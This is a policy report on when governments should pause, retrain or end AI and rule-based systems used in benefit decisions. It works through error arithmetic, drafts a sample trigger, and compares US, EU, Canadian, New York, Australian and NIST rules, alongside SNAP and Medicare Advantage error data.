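# Criteria for pausing, retraining and ending AI systems in government benefit decisions, and for judging a pilot a failure

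## What these systems do and what a stopping criterion contains

Governments use software to make, recommend or prioritise decisions about people's claims to public money, care and services. These benefit decision systems may be sets of coded rules or statistical models trained on past cases. The agency running a system will eventually have to decide whether to keep, pause, rebuild or end it. A stopping criterion is a rule, written before launch, that ties a measured result to one of those actions.

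No single rule suits every system, because the harm an error does to a claimant depends on what the software does. *Spectrum AI* (2024), a discussion of how to regulate AI in benefit claims, argues that risk may vary more within this field than between it and other fields, and that regulation that misjudges this variation will harm modernisation that agencies urgently need.

### Four uses

When a parent applies for help with food costs, eligibility software reads the payslips they upload, adds up the household's income, compares the total with the legal limit and recommends approving or denying the application. If it misreads one payslip, the family may lose the benefit, or receive money that the agency later wants back.

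Fraud scoring produces a probability instead of an answer. In Britain the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, a benefit whose new claimants can ask for part of their first payment early. Counsel's *Good decision making* describes a model, trained on past fraudulent claims, that gives each request a risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff to review. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the tool, staff decide every flagged request without seeing the score or knowing that a model sent the case. Some of the requests they review are selected at random. When staff approve a flagged request, the flag delays payment by a median of one day. The flag leads to a check before payment, and DWP told an MP in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI to refer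 claims directly for fraud investigation.

Other systems decide how much help a person gets. In Australia, an algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool sorts older people into funding levels for support at home, and the level limits how many hours of care they can buy. Human assessors gather the information. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that assessors have been unable to override the result since November 2025, and that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the decision to remove that power dates from the run-up to the 2024–25 budget.

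The last use is approving treatment under public insurance. For example, a surgeon asks the insurer to approve a knee operation in advance. Software compares the patient's notes with the coverage rules, then approves the request or passes it to a clinician. A wrong refusal may later be reversed, but the patient will have waited weeks for the operation.

### Counting the errors of a yes/no flag

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims in a month, 700 of which need investigation. A model flags 1,000 claims, and 420 of those need investigation. The model has therefore flagged 580 claims wrongly, missed 280 that need investigation, and correctly left 8,720 unflagged.

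| | Needs investigation | Does not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 420 (true positives) | 580 (false positives) | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 280 (false negatives) | 8,720 (true negatives) | 9,000 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a person whom the system wrongly flags, or in other uses a person who wrongly faces a denial or an investigation. A false negative is a case that the system should have flagged and did not. Four common measures come out of the table:

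- Recall, the share of the cases needing investigation that the model finds: 420 / 700 = 60%.
- The share of flags that are wrong: 580 / 1,000 = 58%. Its complement, 42%, goes by the name of precision.
- The false positive rate, the share of sound claims that the model flags: 580 / 9,300, or about 6.2%.
- Accuracy, the share of all claims that the model sorts correctly: (420 + 8,720) / 10,000 = 91.4%.

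Accuracy is the least useful of these measures, although it looks the best. A model that flagged nobody would be right about all 9,300 sound claims and score 93%, while finding none of the 700 unsound ones. When a system looks for something rare, its accuracy mostly reflects how rare that thing is. The 58% and the 6.2% both describe the same 580 people, first as a share of everyone flagged and then as a share of everyone with a sound claim. A supporter and a critic of the system can therefore each quote a true figure and appear to disagree about the facts.

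The agency doesn't see the whole table either. It knows the 420 and the 580 because staff review the 1,000 flagged claims, but the 280 missed cases are among 9,000 claims that nobody looked at again. To estimate them, the agency needs an audit sample, which is a random set of cases that qualified staff decide again. In this example about 3% of unflagged claims need investigation, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 16 of them, subject to sampling error. Without such a sample, the agency can only guess at recall, the false positive rate and accuracy.

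DWP uses its random draw for a related purpose. It compares what staff find in the random group with what they find among the flagged requests, and reports that the model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show what share of the flags are wrong. If 7% of randomly drawn requests were fraudulent, a model three times better would be correct on about 21% of its flags and wrong on about 79%. If 2% were fraudulent, it would be wrong on about 94%. The model in the table does six times better than chance, with 42% of its flags correct against a base rate of 7%, but most of its flags are still wrong.

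Whether 58% is tolerable depends on what happens to the 580. For a DWP advance, the typical consequence is a day's delay. Srinivasan and Laird (2025), in *To AI or Not to AI*, a guide for public agencies from the Center for Democracy & Technology, describe a system that California's Employment Development Department bought during the pandemic to detect fraudulent claims. Its use led to 1.1 million claims being invalidated, more than half of them legitimate. The share of errors is similar to that in the table, but here an error meant that somebody lost a benefit.

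This arithmetic suits a flag, an approval or a yes/no decision on eligibility. For a care level, which is a matter of degree, an agency can still count the people the tool places below the level a qualified assessor would choose, but it should also record how far below.

### Pause, retraining, termination and pilot

Pausing a system means temporarily taking it out of live decisions while the agency decides cases another way, called the fallback process. This might use caseworkers, an older set of rules or checks on a random selection of cases. An agency that has let its caseworkers go has no fallback process, so in practice it cannot pause the system.

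Retraining means fitting the model again on new or reweighted data. This produces a new version with its own errors, so the agency has to test it like any other version. One reason to retrain is drift, a change in claimants, data or rules that makes a model less accurate.

Termination ends the use permanently. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, agencies shut down and wipe servers and storage, and end cloud services so that no data remains. An agency that may need old decisions for appeals should copy the records first.

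A pilot is a use limited in scale and time, meant to show whether wider use is justified. In *Trying It Out*, a review of British government pilots, Jowell (2003) calls a pilot a "test run" and separates pilots that measure a policy's effects from those that test how to deliver it. The purpose must be explicit in advance because the methods and timetable depend on it. Jowell also found some pilots redundant because ministers had already settled the policy, leaving the pilots no real chance of influencing anything.

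A pilot can succeed even when the system it tests fails. Jowell counts a pilot that reveals a flawed policy as a success, because it may have averted a larger embarrassment. A pilot fails when it ends without showing whether the system works, for instance because nobody recorded how the existing process performed over the same period. That process is usually the comparator, meaning the standard against which an agency judges the system's results.

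Jowell also insists that a pilot should run its full course, since early results can mislead and some policies take time to become established. This is hard to reconcile with any rule for stopping early. The solution is to write two kinds of rule: a limit on harm to claimants that applies from the first day, and a test of whether the system is worth having that applies only at the planned end.

### The parts of a trigger

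A trigger consists of a measure, a limit and a time window that together set off a named action. The agency fixes these in advance. To be usable, a trigger must also identify the data source, the person responsible and the condition for restarting.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 12* requires Australian agencies to select several complementary measures, because a single one can give false confidence, and to work out whether a false positive or a false negative would do more damage. An overall error rate can also hide whether errors fall more heavily on some groups. The limit sets the value of a measure that triggers a decision, and the window sets how long the result must persist. Errors continue during the window, so if the agency in the table checks its figures once a quarter, it will wrongly flag about 1,740 people before anyone has to look.

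The data should come from somewhere other than the team or vendor with the most to lose. Official guidance on the person responsible tends to focus on alerts. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 37* says that agencies should define thresholds, severity levels and who receives a warning at each level. But receiving a warning doesn't give someone the authority to switch a system off. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, goes further and says that whoever oversees a benefits system needs actual power to modify it, suspend it or end its use. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* adds that operators must understand when, why and how to intervene.

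The action needs the same precision. Statement 37 recommends a decision matrix for choosing which components to update, so the agency has to provide for stopping the system elsewhere in its plans. A US defence toolkit, DoD's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, goes further and calls for conditions under which a system is retired automatically. Agencies most easily forget the restart condition, and without one a pause either continues indefinitely or ends when someone becomes impatient. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, pairs thresholds for deactivating a system with criteria for putting updated components back into use.

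Under DWP's published rule for the Advances model, the department retrains the model if there is a "significant reduction in performance" or if a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities. The rule includes an action and two loosely defined measures, but no threshold for a significant reduction, no period over which to measure it, and no provision for pausing the model.

A complete trigger for the fraud model in the table might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

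> If, in any calendar month, staff find that more than 65% of the claims the model flagged did not need investigation, the Director of Claims Operations will take the model out of live use by the end of the next working day. The figure is based on the outcome staff record for each flagged claim, and internal auditors check it every month by deciding 100 of those claims again. During the pause, staff will select claims for investigation using the written rules in force before launch, and no claimant will wait longer for payment because of an earlier flag. A corrected version of the model may go live once it has run for two months on real cases without affecting anyone, and an audit sample shows that no more than 58% of its flags are wrong and that it finds at least 60% of the cases needing investigation. The head of internal audit must agree to the restart in writing. If no version passes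 within six months, the agency will permanently stop using the model.

At 1,000 flags a month, the limit allows 650 wrong ones, 70 more than at launch. Setting the limit requires a judgment about what claimants should have to bear. Statistical analysis can't supply that judgment, but it can estimate how often a sound model would exceed the limit by chance alone.

The specimen also fails to detect a fall in recall. Suppose the model flags only 300 claims, with 42% of them right as before. The share of wrong flags stays at 58%, so the criterion isn't triggered, but the model now finds only 126 of the 700 cases, and recall has dropped from 60% to 18%. A second trigger based on recall would catch this, but it would require auditing a sample of unflagged claims every month.

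### Why the criteria come before launch

Once an agency has spent money on a system and defended it in public, a poor result becomes easier to explain away. Srinivasan and Laird warn agencies against the sunk cost fallacy, in which past spending becomes a reason to continue. They want agencies to record baselines before choosing a solution, and to ask at the start how much worse their performance figures may get and how they would retire the system.

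In July 2025, DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that for some age groups the model flagged people more often but was right about them less often. The department conceded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it. It still judged continued use "reasonable and proportionate", citing human review, the short delays and the model's threefold advantage over random selection. In April 2026, Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. By Trendall's calculation, that is under 0.2% of advances a year, and the cost of building and running the tool is unknown. The department sent MPs an effectiveness assessment in July 2026, according to the listing for DWP's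 *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

None of this proves that DWP should have stopped. The delays are short, and a person decides each flagged case. But "three times better than random" and "less than £5 million" are both true, and if DWP had published a limit on either, outsiders would have known which one counted. Australia's care tool is similarly hard to judge. A sixfold rise in review requests may mean that the tool misjudges people, or that more of them have learned how to complain. The government has since committed A$18.1 million to reviewing and refining the tool (The Medical Republic, *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*). By July 2026 the minister was promising human oversight of contested decisions (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*).

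An agency knows least about a system before launch, so a limit it sets then may later look foolish. *Welfare reform lessons learned*, from Britain's National Audit Office, contrasts a child maintenance scheme, whose managers used clear operational criteria to postpone its roll-out several times, with Universal Credit, where the department at first held too rigidly to fixed deadlines. The auditor also wanted a clear process for revising plans as circumstances change. Applied to a trigger, this means an agency may change a limit, provided that it gives its reasons in writing and makes the change before seeing the results it will judge against the new limit.

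## What laws and official guidance require

Several governments require their agencies to stop using certain systems. Their rules differ in what triggers that duty and who must act on it, and some barely cover pilots.

### The US memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, sets the AI rules for US federal agencies. Its current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. M-25-21 sets the strictest requirements for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding applications for critical federal benefits, checking whether people still qualify, detecting fraud or setting penalties in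 benefit cases, or allocating care under public insurance.

A benefit decision system can still fall outside these rules. OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that follows only rules written by people, so an eligibility calculator with a coding error may not count. An agency can also rebut the presumption by documenting that the output is not a principal basis for the decision, although having a human check the result is not enough by itself. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, so it would not cover a system like California's pandemic fraud system, which belonged to a state agency.

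M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using a covered AI system in two situations. The firmer requirement is procedural. For each high-impact use, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals, and take feedback from users and the public. If a use doesn't comply with these seven minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The other requirement is that agencies have a plan to discontinue a high-impact system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", and stop using it if they can't properly mitigate the risk.

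OMB doesn't define an appropriate level. In the previous section, 58% of the fraud model's flags were wrong. If that share rose to 80%, the agency could keep using the model and still comply, provided it had followed the seven practices and nobody in the agency judged 80% inappropriate. The agency would have to stop using a far better model if that model had no impact assessment.

The impact assessment is still a good place to put a trigger. It must state the expected benefit, using specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and compare the system with the agency's existing process. It must also include a schedule for reassessment, the findings of a reviewer who did not help develop the system, and the signature of whoever accepts the risk. If an agency added a limit, a time window and a named action, it would have most of a stopping criterion. The agency would have to choose the time window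 itself, because OMB's monitoring rules require periodic human review only "where feasible" and set no frequency.

M-25-21 also does not name an official who must switch off a failing system. Each agency's Chief AI Officer oversees compliance, but the power to accept risk sits at the "lowest appropriate level". OMB encourages agencies to give that power to officials who answer for the programme's results. These officials will know the system well but will often have the most reason to keep it. Claimants can't use the memorandum to make an agency switch a system off, since OMB specifies that it creates no rights for the public.

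### Waivers and pilots

A Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate the decision. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and certify each year that the waiver is still valid. It can recertify a waiver any number of times.

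Pilots are exempt from all seven practices, without a waiver, if they meet four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The Chief AI Officer must certify that it may go ahead, and the agency must track that certification centrally. People who may interact with the system must be able to opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must also apply the minimum practices "where practicable".

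OMB sets no maximum scale or duration for a pilot, so the agency decides whether a nine-month trial on 20,000 claimants counts as limited. None of the conditions requires the agency to say in advance what result would end the pilot. An agency arguably still needs a plan for discontinuing a pilot that performs badly, because that duty is separate from the minimum practices, but OMB doesn't say so explicitly.

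Exempting pilots from some requirements makes sense, because an agency often can't complete an impact assessment without guessing until it has tried the software on real cases. But the exemption also covers monitoring and appeals, which protect the people whose claims the pilot affects. Agencies therefore face the fewest federal requirements when their systems are least tested. The opt-out is unlikely to replace these protections in benefit cases, since few fraud units would let claimants decline to be scored.

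The exemption may also cover a large share of federal AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analysed agencies' published inventories of their AI uses and found that nearly 60% of uses with a known stage were in pilot or pre-deployment. That figure covers all kinds of AI, including many uses that don't affect benefit claimants.

### Why OMB leaves the limits to agencies

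M-25-21's stated purpose is to speed up AI adoption. OMB wants agencies to remove bureaucratic bottlenecks, keep risk rules to the minimum necessary for trustworthy use, and match their precautions to the expected risk. OMB presents delegating risk decisions as a way to allow swift action. Agencies may add stricter practices of their own.

Under the previous administration, OMB defended agency discretion on the ground that risk depends heavily on context. Its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments on the earlier memorandum, M-24-10, gives the example of a tool that summarises text, which needs different testing for a veteran's benefit application than for a news article. OMB declined to commit to budget penalties for agencies that failed to comply. It also rejected a proposal that agencies publicly name the person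 responsible for each part of their compliance plans, because staff and duties change.

These are good arguments against a single error limit for the whole government, but weak ones against requiring each agency to set and publish its own limit, which would allow for every difference in context that OMB describes. Neither memorandum includes such a requirement.

### What the 2024 memorandum required

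M-24-10, issued under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gave more grounds for stopping an AI system. An agency could not use a system unless tests showed that it would deliver its expected benefits and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks. If the risks to rights or safety later exceeded "an acceptable level" and mitigation didn't reduce them enough, the agency had to stop using the system as soon as practicable. It also had to stop using AI in its decisions if it could not adequately mitigate a risk of unlawful discrimination against protected classes. At least once a year, the agency had to conduct a human review that included a new test in real conditions. It also had to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits.

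M-25-21 dropped the annual minimum, the notice requirement and the separate requirement to stop using a system because of discrimination. But the memo it replaced was no more precise about performance, because it let each agency decide what level of risk was acceptable.

M-24-10 was stricter about pilots than the 2025 memorandum. It excluded vendor evaluations and tests in controlled conditions from the minimum practices, but had no general exemption for pilots on real cases. It encouraged limited releases as the last stage of testing, with strong monitoring and safeguards. Langevin's comparison of the two memoranda for the Federation of American Scientists, *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), identifies the pilot exemption as new. It also calls the 2025 test for waivers more permissive, but this is mistaken, because the phrase it cites, about an unacceptable impediment, appears in both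 memoranda.

OMB repeatedly postponed the deadline for compliance. Its draft gave agencies until August 2024, and the final version of M-24-10 gave them until 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year on request. ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 206 uses that received extensions, which it puts at 91% of those affecting rights or safety. Brookings counts 351 such uses in the same year's inventory, which would make the share about 59%. On either count, most of the systems that had to comply or stop got more time. M-25-21 then replaced M-24-10 and gave agencies another 365 days, until 3 April 2026.

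### After the April 2026 deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the trade news outlet FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied with the deadline. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of federal standards. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and either retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, where the requirements don't apply. Five departments had posted no update and did not reply, including Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare.

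Other agencies decided that their systems were not high-impact after all. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it for two office assistants. These decisions may well have been correct, since neither kind of tool obviously makes decisions about people. Still, relabelling a system is easier than fixing it or switching it off. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses across government that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then ruled were not. Many agencies said this was because the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision process at all. That test would certainly cover a fraud score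 that only sends a claim to a caseworker, while an agency could argue either way under the current test.

Waivers have been rare. FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the tool wasn't classed as high-impact. An agency has little need for a waiver if it can reclassify the system, call it a pilot or leave the form incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required risk information. Agencies may have filled some of those gaps when they updated their entries in April.

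Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, kept finding problems later in the year:

- At the VA, clinicians were using general-purpose chatbots for patient documentation, but the department had not classed the tools as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). The watchdog gathered its evidence before the April deadline.
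- The Small Business Administration, which had reported no high-impact uses at all, needed better ways of classifying them, as reported by Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.
- The tax service was inconsistent in how it tracked data-quality checks on high-impact models, according to Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. For some of its AI uses it had not yet assessed the risks (Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

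Staffing may become the harder constraint. In October, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Human oversight is one of the seven minimum practices, and pausing a system also requires caseworkers.

The April deadline made some agencies stop using AI, which most guidance does not do. But in FedScoop's survey, the agencies that stopped did so because of unmet requirements. The survey mentions no agency that ended a system because its measured error rate was too high.

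### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is legislation, with regulators outside the agency to enforce it. Its Annex III classes as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It is less clear whether this covers a tool that only selects people for investigation.

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. A benefits agency is a deployer if it buys a system, and both provider and deployer if it builds its own.

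Article 26 contains the clearest duty to pause. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. The agency need not prove harm first. Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out.

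Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that a system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, which include breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident, or ten days if someone has died.

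The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance, and to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. A European agency should therefore receive an accuracy figure from its supplier, which it can use as the limit in a trigger. But the supplier chooses that figure, which may describe only overall accuracy.

The EU AI Act covers pilots in more detail than the American rules do. A provider that wants to test an Annex III system in real conditions before putting it on the market generally needs the market surveillance authority's approval of its test plan and informed consent from participants. The test may last up to six months and be extended once for up to six more. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, it must mitigate the problem at once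 or, failing that, either suspend the test until it has done so or end it. These rules protect participants well, but they apply only to testing before release. An agency that buys a finished product and tries it in one region has only the ordinary duties of a deployer.

Few of these duties bind benefit agencies yet. The Act's rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For systems that public authorities already use, the 2024 text gives providers and deployers until 2 August 2030. An agency that already runs a fraud model could therefore have no legal duty to suspend it under Article 26 for nearly four years.

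### Canada and New York

Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* promises AI that is justified, fair and safe. The binding details are in the separate Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Before a system goes into production, the department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that gives the system a percentage score and places it at one of four levels. A score above 50% puts the system at level III or IV, where a human must make the final decision and the department must have a contingency plan or backup system in case the software becomes unavailable.

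That last requirement amounts to a fallback process. The score measures how much damage a system might do, not how often it is wrong. The senior official responsible for the programme must monitor outcomes on a schedule, but the Directive does not expressly require ending a system's use after a bad result. The Directive applies to systems in production and excludes test environments. A pilot that decides real claims would seem to count as production, but a model running in shadow mode, on real cases but without affecting anyone, probably would not.

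New York State came closest to requiring an automatic stop. Its LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, required state agencies to test automated decision systems for accuracy and bias at least every two years. If an assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system and any information it had produced. The act did not allow agencies to try mitigation first, and it did not say how large a disparity had to be to count as bias. Almost any model shows some difference between groups in a large enough sample, so the act could have ended nearly every system or none, depending on how strictly it was read.

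An amendment in February 2025 rewrote the act around a public inventory of automated tools and protections for state employees, and it appears to have removed the requirement to stop using a system found to be biased. A New York agency should check the current wording before telling claimants that a biased system will be switched off.

### The Australian standard and the NIST framework

Australia's AI technical standard gives more practical advice than the American memoranda on how to set up measures, warnings and shutdown (see the previous section). But it leaves the agency to decide when to stop a system, so a department could follow all this advice and still set thresholds so loose that no warning ever went out.

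The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary. Its provision Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to override, disengage or deactivate systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. Govern 1.7 covers safe decommissioning. The framework also advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely where severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, until they can manage the risk.

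NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance because it considers that this depends on the organisation and the use. Manage 2.4 is still helpful to a benefits agency because it ties deactivation to intended use. An agency that has written down what a system is for, and how well it should perform, already has much of what it needs to set a limit.

### The texts compared

None of these texts sets a numeric limit on errors, disparities or overturned decisions that would oblige an agency to stop a benefit decision system. Their numbers are mostly deadlines, review intervals and, in Canada's case, a risk score. The EU comes nearest by requiring providers to set their own thresholds for testing. Procurement contracts and court orders can add firmer terms, and a Medicare pilot has its own statutory test.

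| Text | What obliges a stop | Who must act | Numeric limit on performance | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US M-25-21 (in force) | Failure to follow the minimum practices; risk the agency can't properly mitigate | The agency; no named official | None | Exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions |
| US M-24-10 (replaced in 2025) | As above, plus unproven benefits and discrimination the agency can't mitigate | The agency; no named official | None | No general exemption |
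| EU AI Act (high-risk duties postponed) | Reason to consider that use may present a risk; breach of the Act | Deployer suspends; provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls | None in the Act; providers set test thresholds | Tests before release need approval and generally consent, for six months, extendable once |
| Canada's Directive | No express duty | Senior programme official monitors outcomes | None; the percentage score measures potential impact | Test environments excluded |
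| New York's LOADinG Act | A finding of bias, as signed in 2024; apparently removed in 2025 | The agency | None | No separate rule in the 2024 text |
| Australia's technical standard | The agency's own thresholds | Whoever the agency designates | None; agencies set their own | Guidance covers the whole life of a system |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Results inconsistent with intended use; severe or imminent harm | Whoever the organisation designates | None, deliberately | No separate regime |

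## Choosing the measures that count as failure

A fraud model may save money while delaying payments to people who need them, and an eligibility tool may calculate payments correctly while turning away people who qualify. An agency must therefore decide before a pilot which results would count as failure. The main candidates are wrong payments and denials, delay, burden on claimants, harm that appears later, cost, and error rates that differ between groups. The usual measure of each can improve while claimants fare worse.

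### Wrong payments and wrong denials

SNAP, the US food aid programme, has separate measures for wrong payments and wrong denials. For payments, states check a random sample of households receiving benefits, and federal reviewers recheck some of those cases. The payment error rate is the total of overpayments and underpayments divided by the benefits paid. An error of $58 a month or less counts as zero if the household was eligible. USDA (2026) put the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, above Congress's 6% threshold.

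The payment error rate does not cover people who received nothing. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, points out that a state could get the rate to zero by denying every application. States have a financial incentive to lower the rate because, from fiscal year 2028, most states with rates of 6% or more will have to pay between 5% and 15% of benefit costs.

*Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) shows that the formula can reward approvals as well as denials. Enrolling a household lowers a state's payment error rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. A state at 10% therefore lowers its rate by enrolling a household with a $500 benefit and an expected error of $20, but raises it if the expected error is $75. This favours claimants whose circumstances are easy to verify. Overpaying an eligible household by up to $58 also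 lowers the rate, because the overpayment adds to total benefits without counting as an error. Software tuned to minimise the rate could learn to favour easily verified claimants and to make small overpayments.

It's harder to tell whether states have acted on these incentives. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, and FRAC attributes the fall to states denying eligible people or pushing them away. Corinth compared states and found no link between the strength of their incentives to cut error rates and the size of their caseload declines. The pressure may still have affected all states alike, which his method could not detect.

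For denials, reviewers check a sample of cases in which a state refused, ended or suspended benefits. The resulting case and procedural error rate was 44.5% nationally in fiscal year 2023. This rate counts late or unclear notices and faulty procedures as well as inaccurate decisions. According to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, 17% of the decisions themselves were inaccurate. FRAC therefore overstates the problem when it treats a rate above 50% as meaning that more than half of these people lost benefits wrongfully. An agency that wants to know how many people its pilot wrongly denies should track inaccurate decisions separately.

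### What appeals leave out

Without an audit sample, an agency may rely on its overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that it reverses. This rate can reveal little because it leaves out decisions that nobody appeals. One example is Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover to older and disabled Americans. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in 2024. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

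By those figures, appeals reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total. If every unchallenged denial was correct, at most 9% of all denials were wrong. If unchallenged denials were wrong as often as challenged ones, the share was about 81%. An agency can't determine from the overturn rate where in that range the actual error rate falls.

Reviewing a random sample of denials can show how often they are wrong. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* reviewed 250 denials from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. Advisory Board (2022) reports that insurers had reversed only about 3% of the denials. The sample is old and small, but the share of denials that were wrong is the right thing to measure.

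Overturn rates also depend on how the appeals system works. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may make insurers review the first appeal more carefully. The higher rate could therefore reflect more careful review as much as worse denials. A high overturn rate is a good reason to audit a sample of denials, but denials can still be unsound when the rate is low.

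### Delay and burden

Agencies and insurers often report delay as a median, which can hide very long waits. If software approves 70% of requests within minutes, the median will be a few minutes even if everyone else waits six weeks. In KFF's 2025 data, the median wait for a standard request was about one day, but KFF notes that insurers don't have to publish the range.

A pilot should report the share of cases still undecided at the legal deadline and how long the slowest 5% of cases take. It should measure time from the first request until the claimant receives what they were owed, including any appeal, so that a fast but wrong denial doesn't count as good service.

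Burden is the time and effort a claim takes: calls, forms, interviews, and documents the claimant must find and upload. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that one in three applicants is denied because they don't make it through the process, not because they are ineligible. This often doesn't show up in agency records. FRAC describes applicants who can't reach a caseworker for a compulsory interview. The state records these cases as proper denials for "failure to complete interview", not as errors. Similarly, a document checker that rejects blurred photographs could drive away thousands of eligible people without raising the error rate. To find them, the agency can contact a random sample of people whose claims closed for missing paperwork and check whether they qualified.

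A target for any of these measures also has to be believable. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026) set goals of 6% for payment errors, 95% for timeliness and 1% for errors in denials and terminations. The state's error rate for denials and terminations was 53.56% the year before, according to the table in NCDHHS's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. When a goal is that far from current performance, missing it gives managers no particular reason to act.

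### Harm further on

Some harm appears months after the decision. SNAP households typically have to repay overpaid benefits even when they weren't at fault, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities attributes more than half of the dollar value of errors in fiscal year 2022 to state agencies. An overpayment that looks like a gain for a family in the pilot's data may therefore become a debt. A refused stay in a rehabilitation unit may lead to a hospital admission that a different budget pays for.

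An agency can measure how benefit decisions affect claimants by following a sample of them for a year through health, debt and housing records, or by interviewing them. The results come slowly and are hard to interpret, since people refused benefits often differ in other ways from people who receive them.

A substitute measure that is easy to collect can hide harm. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) discusses ImpactPro, a commercial tool that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. People with poor access to care have lower costs, so the tool could rate them as healthier than they were. A pilot that judged harm by later medical spending would make the same mistake and count someone who went without treatment as a success.

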